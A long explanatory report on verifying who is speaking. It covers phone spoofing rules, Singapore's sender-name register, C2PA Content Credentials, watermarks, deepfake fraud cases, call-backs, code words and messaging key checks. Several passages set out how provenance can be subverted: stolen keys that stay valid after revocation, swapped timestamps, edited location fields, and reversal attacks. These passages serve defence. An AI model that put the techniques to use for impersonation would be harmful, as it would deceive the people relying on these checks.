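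The two series diverged only in 2024, when Do Not Call complaints rose by 26% and spoofing complaints fell by a further 8%. We would expect this if unwanted callers were switching from spoofed numbers to their own. But this is only one year of data, and one complaint can count in both series. People also can't always tell that a number was spoofed, so these complaints are a rough measure at best.

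The FCC's latest rules fit the same interpretation, since they concern who can get real numbers. On 19 November 2026 the FCC voted to bar several Chinese telecoms firms from direct access to US phone numbers, as Phillips (2026) reports in *Fed up with robocalls?*. Internet phone companies in general will need new certifications for such access, according to Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*. A robocaller with its own number has no need to spoof and can correctly receive an A.

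### Singapore's register of names

A text message can display a name, such as a bank's, in place of a phone number. Without controls, an impostor can enter the bank's name as the sender, and many phones will then show the fake message in the same thread as the bank's earlier, genuine ones, which makes it more believable.

Singapore's telecoms regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), set up a register of sender names in March 2022, after a surge in text scams. An organisation could register its name, and phone companies would then block texts from anyone else using it. Joining was voluntary, and just over 120 organisations had joined by August (IMDA, 2022). Impostors could no longer send texts under those organisations' names, but they could still use the name of any organisation that had not joined.

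On 31 January 2023, registration became compulsory for every organisation that texts under a name. Phones now show messages from unregistered names as coming from "Likely-SCAM", a label IMDA compares to a spam folder. A sender has to prove its identity before its name appears, whereas the earlier voluntary scheme let anyone use a name until its owner claimed it. The number of registered organisations rose from 198 in October 2022 to nearly 4,000 by the end of 2023.

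Scam cases that began with a text fell after both steps. According to IMDA, they dropped by 64% between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022, and by another 70% in the three months after registration became compulsory. IMDA does not state which earlier period it used for the 70% figure.

The register probably deserves much of the credit, but not all of it. The first fall is measured from a surge, so some decline was likely anyway. The second is harder to attribute to the register, because phone companies had recently begun to scan texts on their networks and filter out likely scams. A scan can stop a fraudulent text whatever name it displays, so these figures can't isolate the register's effect.

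Taiwan has a simpler arrangement for official messages. Government agencies text from a single short number, 111, so citizens have only one number to remember and the government has only one channel to guard. This can't cover thousands of shops and banks. It also depends on all agencies using it, because if some keep texting from ordinary numbers, people can't infer much when a supposed tax notice comes from a number other than 111.

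### Where the impostors went

Unlike the American system, Singapore's uses no signatures to stop foreign callers from posing as local ones. Since December 2022, phone companies have blocked spoofed calls that arrive from abroad displaying a Singapore number. International calls displaying a Singapore number fell 97%, from about 700 million in the first nine months of 2022 to 18 million in the same months of 2023. Phone companies judged 12 million of the 18 million to be spoofed and blocked them. The rest presumably included Singaporeans calling home while travelling.

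Singapore's crude rule, enforced by blocking, removed most of one kind of spoofing within a year, while a sophisticated signature that other companies could ignore had no clear effect on American complaints for at least two years. The comparison is imperfect because Singapore counted attempted calls and the FCC counted complaints. Singapore also had an easier task, since a local number on a call from abroad is already suspicious. But the email and text figures also suggest that compulsion helps. Unauthenticated mail fell when Gmail made authentication a condition of delivery, and registrations in Singapore rose twentyfold after the government made them compulsory.

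Whether impostors then moved to other channels is harder to establish. Within each system, they have clear ways around authentication, such as look-alike domains for email and rented numbers or lax carriers for calls. If they moved between systems, one kind of fraud should rise as another falls, but the Singapore figures only hint at this. Text scams made up about 8% of scam reports in mid-2022, so eliminating them would have reduced the total only slightly. The annual total did not fall until 2025, which could be because scammers switched channels or because unrelated scams grew.

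When total scam cases in Singapore fell by 27.6% to 37,308, impersonation of government officials rose by 123.6%, according to The Online Citizen's *Scam cases in Singapore fall 27.6 per cent in first recorded decrease* (2026). The report gives no breakdown by channel, but phone companies had been blocking calls that spoofed government agencies' numbers since 2019, and the register had covered official texts for years. Most of these impostors therefore probably deceived their victims without using an official number or a registered name.

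## Can Content Credentials authenticate recorded statements?

Email and phone signatures only have to last for one delivery, because one company signs the message and another checks it on arrival. But people download a video of a public statement, trim it and post it on sites the speaker has never dealt with, so a signature on a recording helps only if it stays with the file and anyone can check it.

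Content Credentials are the main attempt to provide such a signature. They are signed records of where a file came from and how it has changed. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that began in 2021 and includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

### How a file gets its credential

Suppose a city films its mayor ordering an evacuation and publishes the video with a credential. C2PA's explainer and a longer paper, C2PA (2025), describe roughly the following steps.

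1. The city's editing software writes a list of statements about the file, which C2PA calls assertions. One of them has to list the actions that produced the file, such as "created" or "edited". Others can give the place, the tools or any use of AI.
2. The software computes a hash of the video and adds it to the list. This binds the list to that one file, because the hash stops matching if anyone changes a frame.
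3. The software signs the list with a secret key. The signed package is called a manifest, and "Content Credential" is the friendlier name for it.
4. It attaches a certificate, in which a certificate authority states whose key it is.
5. If it is online, it can ask a timestamp authority, a separate service, to sign the current time together with the signature. This shows that the signature existed by then.
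6. It embeds the package in the video file, and the city posts the file.

A viewer opens the file in a checking tool, often a website. The tool recomputes the hash, checks the signature, and looks for the certificate's issuer on a trust list, the set of authorities the tool accepts. If everything passes, it shows the signer, the date and the editing history.

A video assembled from several clips can include each clip's credential, so the viewer can trace each clip's history. The original clips are not in the file, though, so the viewer's tool can't recheck them. It can only show the result that the editing software recorded when it added the clips.

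A valid credential shows that a signer on the list attached the assertions to the file and that nobody has changed either since. C2PA says plainly that this doesn't make the content true, and the assertions could also be wrong.

### Publishers and cameras

A city that signs a video of its mayor confirms that it issued the statement. The city can hardly be mistaken about that, so its signature is about as good as any evidence of the source could be.

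A camera that signs what it captures supports a different claim, that this device recorded this scene. That could help when someone else recorded the speaker and the speaker denies making the statement. But even a camera that works perfectly will sign footage of a lookalike or a deepfake playing on a screen, just as it would sign footage of the mayor.

According to C2PA's explainer, the signing key belongs to the software or hardware that created or edited the file, and the core standard does not cover the identity of people or organisations. Extensions do, but their reliability depends on which identity scheme the creator picked, according to C2PA's security guidance. An impostor can buy the same editing software as a city, so a viewer needs to know whether anybody verified the city's name or somebody just typed it in.

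### Governments that have tried it

In February 2024, weeks after the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, White House AI adviser Ben Buchanan told Business Insider that the administration was working on a way to verify its videos and statements cryptographically. An October 2023 executive order had already called for guidance to federal agencies on authenticating what they publish. The administration seems not to have launched such a system publicly before Biden left office, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

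Arizona's Secretary of State, who oversees the state's elections, published signed images in a pilot programme, but at least one of them later stopped validating.

On 6 October 2026, the UK government announced a trial in which it would sign some of its digital content over the following weeks. Government Communications' *Content Credentials* says this is meant to let the public, journalists and fact-checkers confirm that the material came from government and that nobody had misleadingly altered it. It directs them to Inspect, a free checking tool from Adobe.

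### When a revoked key still works

Six months before the UK trial, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues advised against relying on C2PA for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026). Most of the team is at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. One member works at the US National Security Agency, and another, Neal Krawetz, has long criticized the standard.

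Their most serious finding is that C2PA does not require verification tools to check whether a certificate has been revoked. If a thief steals a signing key, many tools will keep accepting forgeries signed with it even after the owner revokes the certificate.

C2PA made checking whether a certificate has been revoked optional to protect privacy. The only method it allows is to ask the certificate authority about one certificate at a time, which can reveal what the viewer is looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues point out that a tool could instead download the full list of revoked certificates and search it privately, but the standard forbids this.

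On 27 August 2025, Nikon released an update that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs. Eight days later, it confirmed a flaw found by the photographer Adam Horshack. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) recounts how Horshack got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. Nikon suspended the service and announced that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued for the camera.

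That did not stop the forgeries from passing. Cameras that already had a certificate could keep signing as long as their owners did not connect them to Nikon's service. Common checking tools did not look for revocations unless the user changed a setting, and Horshack's forgeries failed only when he forced the check. Golaszewski and colleagues, who date the revocation itself to November 2025, later tested the pug image with two tools that C2PA's certification programme lists as conforming. Adobe's Inspect rated the signature valid and Verifieddit rated it invalid, but neither showed that the certificate had been revoked.

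Browser makers, by comparison, took between three hours and three days to block the stolen eMudhra keys. If somebody stole the UK government's signing key, readers who followed its advice to use Inspect might still see valid signatures on forged announcements, unless Adobe has changed the tool since those tests. Nikon's service was still switched off in August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026).

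### Wrong dates, wrong places and expired files

Three further flaws affect files whose keys nobody has stolen.

The timestamp protects the signature, but nothing in the signed material refers to the timestamp, so someone can replace it and checking tools will display the new date without warning. An honest timestamp authority only certifies the current time, so the most likely abuse is making old material look recent. A genuine evacuation order from last year's fire could be given a new timestamp and seem current during this year's fire, unless the mayor said the date in the recording.

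A signature can also leave parts of a file unprotected. C2PA allows this so that people can remove sensitive details, such as where they took a photograph, without invalidating the credential. But anyone can change the unprotected parts. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone leaves the location unprotected, and when the researchers entered a false one, a conforming tool displayed it with no sign of the change.

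Finally, credentials can expire. The Arizona image validated in January 2025 but failed a year later in two widely used tools, although the file had not changed. This can happen because, as C2PA's paper explains, a credential with no timestamp becomes invalid when its certificate expires. The signer can prevent this by adding a timestamp before then. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, nevertheless describes an ordinary signed photograph as valid indefinitely. US law requires officials to keep federal election records for 22 months, so an election office might have to keep a file after its credential has expired.

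An expired credential makes a real statement look suspect, though it doesn't help an impostor pass off a fake. Someone who sees an old election notice fail validation may well conclude that somebody has tampered with it.

These flaws are real, but the verdict that C2PA achieves none of its security goals makes them sound worse than they are. None of the four examples in the team's summary changes the picture in a file signed with an uncompromised key. An impostor still can't alter the mayor's words in the city's video and keep the city's credential valid. They can change some of the information that accompanies the words, or exploit a key after its owner has withdrawn it.

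### What C2PA has fixed

C2PA doesn't appear to have published a direct reply to the analysis, but it answered some of the same criticisms in an earlier 2025 paper. There, it argues that certificates of this type have been an accepted part of digital security for over 30 years and that web browsers and PDF signatures also rely on them. It also distinguishes faulty products from a faulty standard, and says its certification programme will deal with the products.

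The first point is true but does not answer the criticism, because Golaszewski and colleagues accept that the underlying cryptography is sound. They object to how C2PA has put it together. Browsers use the same kind of certificate, but browser makers also block stolen ones quickly.

The two sides disagree about certification. The Content Authenticity Initiative, an allied group that promotes the standard, says in *Raising the bar for trust* that the certification programme validates whether a product correctly creates, signs and reads credentials. Golaszewski and colleagues say the programme relies largely on what companies report about themselves and doesn't examine source code or how the product behaves. The contradictory results for the Nikon picture support the second account, since two properly tested tools should have agreed.

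In their full paper, Golaszewski and colleagues analysed version 2.2 of the specification and an early version of the certification programme. They say that version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions, though the abstract doesn't list which ones. According to C2PA (2026), version 2.3 changes how tools validate data and detect tampering, and extends credentials to live video. The researchers say that version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns.

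Adding post-quantum signatures to Content Credentials has also become more urgent since then. C2PA's explainer describes support for them as still to come. Meanwhile, credentials can use P-256, a type of key that Google has decided to stop accepting from website certificate issuers.

### Making real footage look fake

A credential can mislead people even when every assertion in it is accurate. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), describes reversal attacks, which make real media look synthetic or synthetic media look real.

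In the main example, an attacker takes a genuine photograph and uses an AI tool to make a trivial change, such as erasing a speck in the background. The tool correctly records that AI modified the image, but a website that reduces this record to an "AI" label will present an essentially real photograph as a fake. A politician could do this to an embarrassing picture and cite the label as evidence that it is fake. This would add to what researchers call the liar's dividend, the benefit a speaker gains by falsely calling a genuine recording fake.

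Young and colleagues recommend that checking tools show where a picture was edited, along with a thumbnail of the original. A viewer could then see that the politician was in the original and only the speck had been removed. This helps only viewers who open the details, so a platform that shows only a short label remains easy to exploit.

Conversely, an AI image can carry a credential claiming that a camera took it, as Horshack's pug image did. A checking tool can catch this if its trust list and revocation information are up to date, but that check is subject to the weakness that Golaszewski and colleagues found.

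### Adding an invisible watermark

The simplest attack on a credential is to delete it. C2PA doesn't protect against complete removal, and many websites remove credentials by accident. An invisible watermark is harder to remove. Software changes the pixels or sound slightly, in a pattern that people don't notice but a decoder can read, and the pattern can survive copying and compression.

Microsoft's team proposes linking the watermark to the credential. The watermark would hold an identification number, and a database would hold a copy of the credential under that number. If a file had lost its credential, a tool could read the watermark, fetch the copy and check the file against the hash in it. Guidance from the NSA (2025) and partner agencies had already described a similar combination, which also uses fingerprints. These are hashes that stay roughly the same after small edits, so a tool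 can look for near matches.

The researchers examined 60 combinations of results a tool might get from a credential, a watermark and a fingerprint. Only 20 justified high confidence. In each of those, either the file still had a valid credential or its watermark led to a stored credential whose hash matched the file.

The second situation is narrower than it sounds, because platforms commonly resize or recompress uploads, and either change alters the hash even if the picture looks identical. The watermark would then lead to the right credential without proving that the picture was unchanged. Young and colleagues would not show such a result to the general public, because people might trust it too much. A journalist could still learn a lot from it by fetching the publisher's original and comparing the two.

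Credentials and watermarks can also contradict each other. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) generated 500 AI images, watermarked them as synthetic, and then gave them credentials that described them as the product of ordinary photo editing. They didn't have to break any cryptography, because C2PA doesn't require a signer to disclose that AI made an image. When they submitted one of these images to a public checking site, the site described it as a human-edited picture and did not mention AI. The site did warn that it didn't recognise the certificate's issuer, because the team had made its own certificate. An impostor with a certificate from a recognised issuer would not trigger that warning.

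The proposed remedy is to read both marks and flag any contradiction. In the team's tests, this classified all 3,500 images correctly, including copies that had been compressed, cropped or captured in a simulated screenshot. The perfect score mostly reflects easy conditions, because the researchers used one strong watermark, knew exactly what to look for and did not try to remove it. In other work cited in Microsoft's study, researchers removed watermarks almost completely with little visible damage. People can also use a generator that doesn't add a watermark.

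Watermarks can be forged too. Someone could add an AI watermark to a copy of a real photograph. Changing the pixels would break the original credential, so the copy would have an AI watermark and no valid credential to counter it. The publisher's own copy would still validate, but people would have to find it first.

### What survives an upload

C2PA says that social media platforms routinely remove or corrupt credentials. The software engineer Sean Goedecke gives the example of a signed image that lost its credential when someone sent it as a Facebook message. He also notes that a credential adds tens or hundreds of kilobytes to each file, which is expensive for a company that handles billions of files.

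In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where few would look. Platforms may have improved in the year since.

When platforms strip Content Credentials from most copies of genuine videos, a missing credential is almost no help in spotting fakes. Suppose a government signs all its videos, nobody can forge its signature, and platforms strip the credential from 95% of the copies people see. Viewers can still confirm that the remaining 5% are real. But the credential is missing from 95% of genuine copies and all fakes, a likelihood ratio of 0.95, so its absence lowers an even chance that a video is real only to 49%. If platforms stripped just 5% of copies, its absence would lower the same chance to 5%.

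New laws may change this, although legislators wrote them mainly to label AI content. The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable form, as far as technically feasible. The duty applies from August 2026, although the European Commission had proposed more time for systems already on the market. Companies that don't comply risk fines of up to 3% of their global revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Explaining deepfake* (Rijo, 2026) describes EU labelling as binding by September.

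California's AI Transparency Act has more to offer a speaker. As Young and colleagues summarised it in January 2026, the law applies in three stages:

| From | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Providers of generative AI | Attach a hidden disclosure to AI output, offer users a visible one, and publish a tool that detects the company's own output |
| January 2027 | Large online platforms | Detect provenance data that follows a recognised standard, keep it where technically feasible, and let users inspect it |
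| January 2028 | Makers of new cameras, phones and recorders sold in the state | Give users the option of adding provenance data to what they capture |

The second stage could end most of the stripping of provenance data, at least on platforms that don't run separate systems for California. But the law requires a platform to display provenance only when it reliably indicates that AI made or substantially altered the content, or that a capture device recorded it. A government's signature on its own announcement indicates neither, so a platform might have to preserve the signature without having to display it.

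California wants disclosures to be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, but Microsoft's researchers object that no current technique can achieve this against a skilled attacker. They also fear that platforms will treat traditional metadata, which anyone can edit, as compliant provenance data, making false dates and places look official.

### A government signing its own video

A government can avoid most of the flaws. It can keep its key on a guarded server, where Microsoft's team found signing most trustworthy, and add a timestamp to every file. It can have the speaker state the date and place, so nobody gains much by changing them in the metadata. If someone steals the key, the government can announce the theft through its press office and website, which helps because checking tools may miss the revocation.

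A citizen who doubts a government video can look for it on the government's website. A credential helps with copies found elsewhere, but those are the most likely to have lost it. For now, signing mainly helps newsrooms and archives that receive the original file. It is still worth doing because it costs a government little and will become more useful if platforms start to preserve credentials. The UK would do better to recommend a tool that reliably checks for revoked keys, and to tell readers whose identity the credential confirms.

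### A witness filming an event

A witness is in a much weaker position, because the person a sceptic suspects of faking the recording also controls the device that signs it. A computer's owner can usually alter any program on it. Special hardware can stop the owner from copying the signing key, but often can't stop an altered program from using it. Phones are better, since Android and iOS can detect many kinds of interference and confirm that the signing software is unmodified. Cameras vary, and an expensive one with a secure chip may protect its key well. Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline device cannot support high confidence. Microsoft has an interest in recommending online signing, since it sells cloud services and co-founded C2PA, but the Nikon case supports the conclusion.

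Version 2.3 lets certificates indicate how secure the signing device was. A tool could then treat a recording from a well-protected phone differently from one made on a laptop, but Microsoft's team found no agreed way to show this difference to the public.

Witnesses often film where the internet is slow or the authorities have shut it off. Without a connection, the device can't get a timestamp, and the credential will expire unless the witness gets online and adds a timestamp in time. A witness can also lose this proof if another owner of the same camera model exploits a flaw in it. When Nikon invalidated its certificates because of such a flaw, it told customers, including those who had never exploited it, that they could no longer use the credentials on their existing photographs as proof of provenance.

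A camera signature can still help if several people film the same event. Rini worried that seemingly independent recordings may all come from one person with one generator. If phones of three different makes signed the recordings, a forger would have to defeat the signing on all three, or stage something convincing enough to film with each, which is harder than generating three files.

Many witnesses also need to stay anonymous. C2PA's explainer gives the example of someone who films police violence at a protest and sends the signed footage to a human rights organisation. The organisation checks the credential, removes the details that would identify the witness, and signs the edited version. The original credential helps convince the organisation, but the public has to rely on the organisation's reputation when deciding whether to believe its account of what it received.

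## How can a speaker be verified in a live conversation?

A listener on a live call usually has only minutes to check who is speaking, often while the caller presses them to act, whereas a viewer can take as long as they like to check a published video. But the listener can do things a viewer can't, such as ask an unexpected question or hang up and call someone else. Two well-documented frauds succeeded, or might have, because the impostor gave the listener little chance to do either.

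### The video call at Arup

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received an email from someone posing as the firm's UK-based chief financial officer (CFO). It invited him to a group video call about confidential transactions. He was suspicious at first, but put his doubts aside after seeing what appeared to be the CFO and other colleagues on the call. He then made 15 transfers totaling $25.6 million (Prakash, 2024, *A deepfake 'CFO' tricked the British design firm*).

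Everyone on the video call except the employee was fake. Police said the fraudsters had made the videos beforehand from public YouTube footage and had no dialogue with the victim, according to the Hong Kong Free Press (HKFP, 2024). The fake finance chief mostly gave instructions and ended the meeting in a hurry, according to The Standard's *HKs first deepfake video conference scam involving HK200 million*. Further payment orders came by instant message, according to the Hong Kong government's *Combating frauds involving deepfake*. Because the employee was in effect watching a recording, asking the finance chief to repeat an account number might have exposed the fraud.

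A call to head office on a number the company already had could have exposed the fraud in time. He discovered it when he eventually checked with head office, but by then the money had gone.

Fraudsters can now impersonate people in live conversations. In July 2026 the FBI warned that scammers were generating video to pose as executives and police officers in real-time chats. In November, US prosecutors charged three people with stealing more than $129 million by using AI to imitate chief executives and lawyers. CBS News' *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million from companies* reports that they targeted thousands of companies.

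Such cases may still be uncommon. Hong Kong police recorded no deepfake scams between January and May 2026, according to a paper for the Hong Kong Legislative Council (2026). But the count leaves out any fake that nobody noticed, because a victim who never doubts the voice will report an ordinary fraud.

### The false Marco Rubio

In May 2025 the FBI warned that people were impersonating senior US officials in texts and AI voice messages, often sent to other officials and their contacts. After some friendly conversation, the impostors sent a link that supposedly led to another messaging service but could give them access to the target's accounts. They then used contact details from hijacked accounts to target more people.

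The following month, someone opened an account on the encrypted messaging app Signal with the display name marco.rubio@state.gov. They used it to contact three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress, and left at least two of the five voicemails that imitated the secretary of state's voice. These details come from a State Department cable described in CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio*. The display name was not a working email address, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The approach was still plausible because, according to CyberScoop, officials in that administration regularly used Signal for government business. Goldman (2025) found no public evidence that any recipient had fallen for it.

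The missing check here was to confirm the new account through an established channel, such as the State Department's switchboard or a diplomat the minister already dealt with. Replying on Signal would only have reached the impostor, and the minister couldn't question a voicemail.

The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) traces this kind of approach to 2023. The impostors open with a subject the target knows well and almost immediately suggest moving to an encrypted app. Later they may ask for a passport copy, a money transfer, a login code, or an introduction to someone else. The introduction may be the most useful to them, because a real acquaintance then vouches for the impostor to the next target.

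Complaints to the FBI about all kinds of government impersonation rose from 17,300 in 2024 to 32,500 in 2025, according to FEDagent's *Cyber Scams Impersonating U.S. Officials Nearly Double in 2025*. Many of these scams came from overseas call centres, so the figures don't show how often anyone imitated a particular official.

### Calling back

An impostor who has a perfect copy of a finance chief's voice and face and has read ten years of her email still can't pick up her phone. Caller ID on an incoming call can be faked, but a call to her number will normally reach whoever holds that number.

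The listener has to get the phone number from somewhere other than the caller, and a quick web search may not be safe. In a July 2026 notice, the FBI described a copy of its own complaints website and said that sponsored search results usually belong to imitators. An impostor can also take over the real number, as the hackers of the SEC's X account did. Sometimes the finance chief doesn't answer, which leaves the employee with an urgent request and no confirmation.

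Call-backs probably fail more often because of social pressure than because of technology. An employee who insists on one is implying that someone who sounds like the boss may be a criminal. In *Fraudsters allegedly used AI to impersonate CEOs*, the Freedom of the Press Foundation treats urgency and secrecy as warning signs, and both also discourage the employee from calling anyone. A company can remove much of the awkwardness by requiring a call-back for every large payment, so that a real finance chief has no reason to take offence.

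### Code words and shared memories

The FBI also advises families to agree on a secret word. Even an impostor who knows a lot about the family won't know the word unless somebody wrote it down or said it where the impostor could hear. But people forget words they never use, and an impostor can claim to be too hurt or frightened to remember. The impostor can also call a daughter in her mother's voice, ask her for the word, and then use it to deceive the mother.

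Software can prove that a caller knows a secret without anybody saying it. In *CallShield* (2026), the two phones share a secret key in advance. The listener's phone sends a new challenge for each call, and the caller's phone combines it with the key and hides the result in the sound of the call. The listener's phone does the same calculation and compares the answers. An eavesdropper learns nothing useful, because the next call will have a different challenge. Verification takes 63 seconds on average, which is fast enough to stop a bank transfer but leaves the listener talking to an unverified caller for the first minute.

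*Ultrasound Watermark* (2026) proposes a different test, in which the caller's smartphone uses inaudible sound to tie the speech to the movements of the speaker's mouth. This makes it harder to play synthetic speech into the call. But evidence that a living person is talking doesn't identify them, so the listener still needs something that links the phone to the person the caller claims to be.

Most people would rather ask about a shared experience. A correct answer is stronger evidence if the experience left no record. Suppose a real friend answers correctly 90% of the time. If an impostor who has read the friend's messages gets 60% right, a correct answer has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. If the question is about a conversation on a walk that neither person wrote about, and the impostor guesses right 5% of the time, the ratio is 18. Asking several questions whose answers are in the same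 email archive adds little, because an impostor who has the archive can probably answer all of them.

These files are getting easier to build. *FBI Sounds Alarm Over Russian Intelligence Signal Phishing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Russian intelligence officers have tried to steal the backup recovery keys of high-risk Signal users. Anyone who can open a backup can read old private conversations, which is where people look for test questions. Real friends also forget things, so a wrong answer is a reason to call back, but it doesn't prove fraud.

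Other checks look for signs of fake video rather than testing the caller's identity. Hong Kong police suggest asking a caller to turn their head, and Prakash suggests asking them to pick up a pencil. Either request would have exposed the prerecorded fake of Arup's finance chief. But these checks rely on flaws in the fake, so they will become less useful as real-time video fakes improve, much as listening for fake voices has.

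### A second approver, or a meeting

Requiring a second person to approve a payment forces the impostor to deceive two people. If each would fall for the fake 20% of the time and they judge independently, both will be fooled 4% of the time. If the second person just asks the first whether the request is genuine, the chance that both are fooled stays near 20%.

The impostor may also supply the second approver. According to the November indictment, described in ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026), the defendants posed as chief executives and told employees to contact lawyers at large international firms who were supposedly working on the same deal, then played the lawyers as well. The other faces on the Arup call had a similar effect. A useful second approver is someone the company chose beforehand who calls the finance chief back personally. Even an impostor who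 imitated the voice perfectly would then need an accomplice inside the company.

A meeting in person exposes even an impostor with a copied voice and a stolen archive, because the impostor doesn't have the principal's body. It is less reliable between strangers, who may have only an identity card to check, and it is too slow for most payments. It is most useful for preparing for later calls, since two people in a room can exchange phone numbers, agree on a code word and compare the keys in their messaging apps.

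### Comparing keys in a messaging app

Apps such as Signal and WhatsApp encrypt messages with keys that the users' phones create. The app's server sends each phone the other's public key, so a server that is hacked or run dishonestly could send its own key instead and read or change everything that passes between them. To rule this out, both users can open a screen that shows a 60-digit number computed from their keys. If the numbers match, each phone has the other's real key. An impostor who intercepts the conversation and imitates a voice perfectly still lacks the secret keys on the two phones.

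The users have to compare the numbers somewhere an impostor can't interfere, preferably face to face. A foreign minister who compared numbers with the Rubio impostor over Signal would have found that they matched, because the minister's phone was connected to the impostor's. The comparison also can't detect a thief who has the principal's unlocked phone.

People seldom compare keys, and many don't know they can. In *Is that you, Alice?*, Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues (2017) asked pairs of friends to send a credit card number over three messaging apps and make sure they were talking to each other. Twelve pairs heard only about the threats, and they completed the key comparison 14% of the time. Most of them made video calls or asked questions only their friend could answer. Another 24 pairs learned that they needed to compare keys, but not how, and 79% of their attempts succeeded. Success ranged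 from 63% on Facebook Messenger to 96% on Viber, which walked users through the comparison during a call. Pairs took an average of 11 minutes to find and complete the comparison.

People who do compare the numbers may not do it carefully. Checking sixty digits is tedious, and some study participants check only part of the number. If someone checks a single group of five digits, one false key in 100,000 will pass, and an attacker can use a computer to generate keys until one does. *The Effect of Length on Key Fingerprint Verification Security and Usability* (2023) concludes that these numbers give considerably less security in practice than their designers intended.

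### Recognising an account instead of a number

Researchers have tried to replace the digits with something easier to judge. In *SOAP* (2024), a system by Linker and Basin, the speaker proves that they control an account with a service such as Microsoft, and the app displays the account name. The listener then only has to decide whether the account belongs to the right person.

Häring, Grohs and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can Johnny be a whistleblower?* with volunteers who played whistleblowers contacting journalists while a government tried to intercept them. In a pilot, the new check misled three of nine people into missing the attack. The researchers then redesigned the app to let users type in the account name they expected and to check it for them. The new version misled only one of 18 people, though six others missed the attack for different reasons.

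*Stress Testing Social Media Authentication Ceremonies of End-to-End Encrypted Messaging* (Alatawi, Rahaman and Saxena, November 2026) reports a far worse result for a related method, in which the app displays the other person's social media profiles. In the study, a simulated dishonest server linked a contact called Bob to newly made fake accounts. The 30 participants accepted the fakes in 93.3% of trials and Bob's supposedly real accounts in 96.3%, so their acceptance was almost no evidence that an account was real (a likelihood ratio of 1.03). They accepted obviously unrelated people only 2% of the time. They spent about 31 seconds on both the real and the fake accounts, so they were not rushing.

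The study's design made a result like this almost inevitable. The app displayed only a picture and a name, the fakes copied both, and no participant already knew Bob. Participants could open the full profiles, and the fakes still did well among those who always did, but the researchers had created the "real" accounts too. A real account with ten years of posts and mutual friends would have been harder to copy. Alatawi and colleagues call their figure a lower bound because most participants reported good security skills. That seems doubtful, because such skills are little help when the app displays nothing that distinguishes a fake, and people who knew Bob might well have done better.

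Their criticism of the design is still sound, because users who distrust the server can't rely on accounts it picks for them. They need a reference from another source, such as an account name printed on a journalist's business card. Alatawi and colleagues also want phones to check keys automatically against a public log, as WhatsApp can, so that users don't have to compare 60 digits. But an ordinary scammer doesn't control the server, and Rubio's impersonator needed only a new account and a recipient who didn't check it.

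### Why these checks don't reach the public

Comparing keys is already a burden for a team. *Sounds Good?* (2024) points out that the apps make each pair of people do it separately, so a group of ten needs 45 comparisons. A mayor who spent 11 minutes comparing keys with each of a million residents would need 21 years of nonstop work. If 1% of them called her office after a suspicious message and each call took two minutes, her staff would spend more than 330 hours answering.

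A bigger problem than time is that anyone who can check a code word can also use it to impersonate the mayor. This is fine between a mother and daughter who trust each other. But if a million residents knew the mayor's code word, any of them could pose as her, so she would need a different word for each resident. A digital signature avoids this problem because residents can check it without knowing the mayor's secret key.

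Most residents also have no shared memories with the mayor to ask about. The FBI warned in October 2026 that scammers were imitating election candidates, using AI-made voices and other tools, to collect donations and personal data. A security specialist quoted in Markovic (2026), *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data*, advised people to verify such messages through a source they find themselves, such as the government's vote.gov website. This is good advice, but following it means leaving the conversation and relying on a published channel.

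Live checks can still protect the public indirectly, because a few people control official channels such as a city's website. The city's web manager may get a call from someone who sounds like the mayor and wants a password reset or an urgent notice posted. A call-back could stop a false evacuation order from appearing on the site, where residents would have good reason to believe it.

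## What do listeners make of a mark, or of its absence?

Signing a city's announcements and guarding its website protects residents only if they notice when the proof is missing. The largest test of whether people notice comes from web browsers.

For years, a company could pay extra for an Extended Validation certificate, which a certificate authority issued only after checking the company's legal identity. Browsers then displayed the company's legal name and country beside the web address. An impostor could copy PayPal's login page but was not supposed to be able to get a certificate in PayPal's name, so a careful visitor would notice the missing name and leave.

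*The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) examined what happened when Google hid this name from 1% of Chrome users and left it visible to another 1%. Each group included millions of browser installations, and over two weeks the groups behaved almost identically. People who could not see the name submitted 43.49 forms per 100 visits to these sites, compared with 43.45 for people who could. They accepted Chrome's offer to fill in their credit card details 55.9% of the time, compared with 55.5%. Among the 20 most popular sites with such certificates, only one had a drop in visits too large to put down to chance.

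The sites were genuine, so nobody was harmed by continuing. But someone visiting a perfect copy of a site would see the same thing, a page that looks right and lacks only the name. The researchers, who all worked at Google, note that a fake at an obviously wrong address might be different, because the missing name could prompt people to look at the address.

They also showed PayPal or HSBC login pages to 1,242 people in the US and UK, and some of the pages gave the company's country as Mexico, Russia or Brazil. This imitated a known trick, in which an impostor registers a company under a famous name in another jurisdiction and gets a certificate for it. The wrong country had no detectable effect on how comfortable people felt about logging in, and at most 8% of any group remarked on it. When people explained why they felt comfortable, no more than 2% mentioned the legal name, while 16% to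 35% mentioned the padlock or "https". Neither of those identifies the company, since an impostor's site at a lookalike address can display both.

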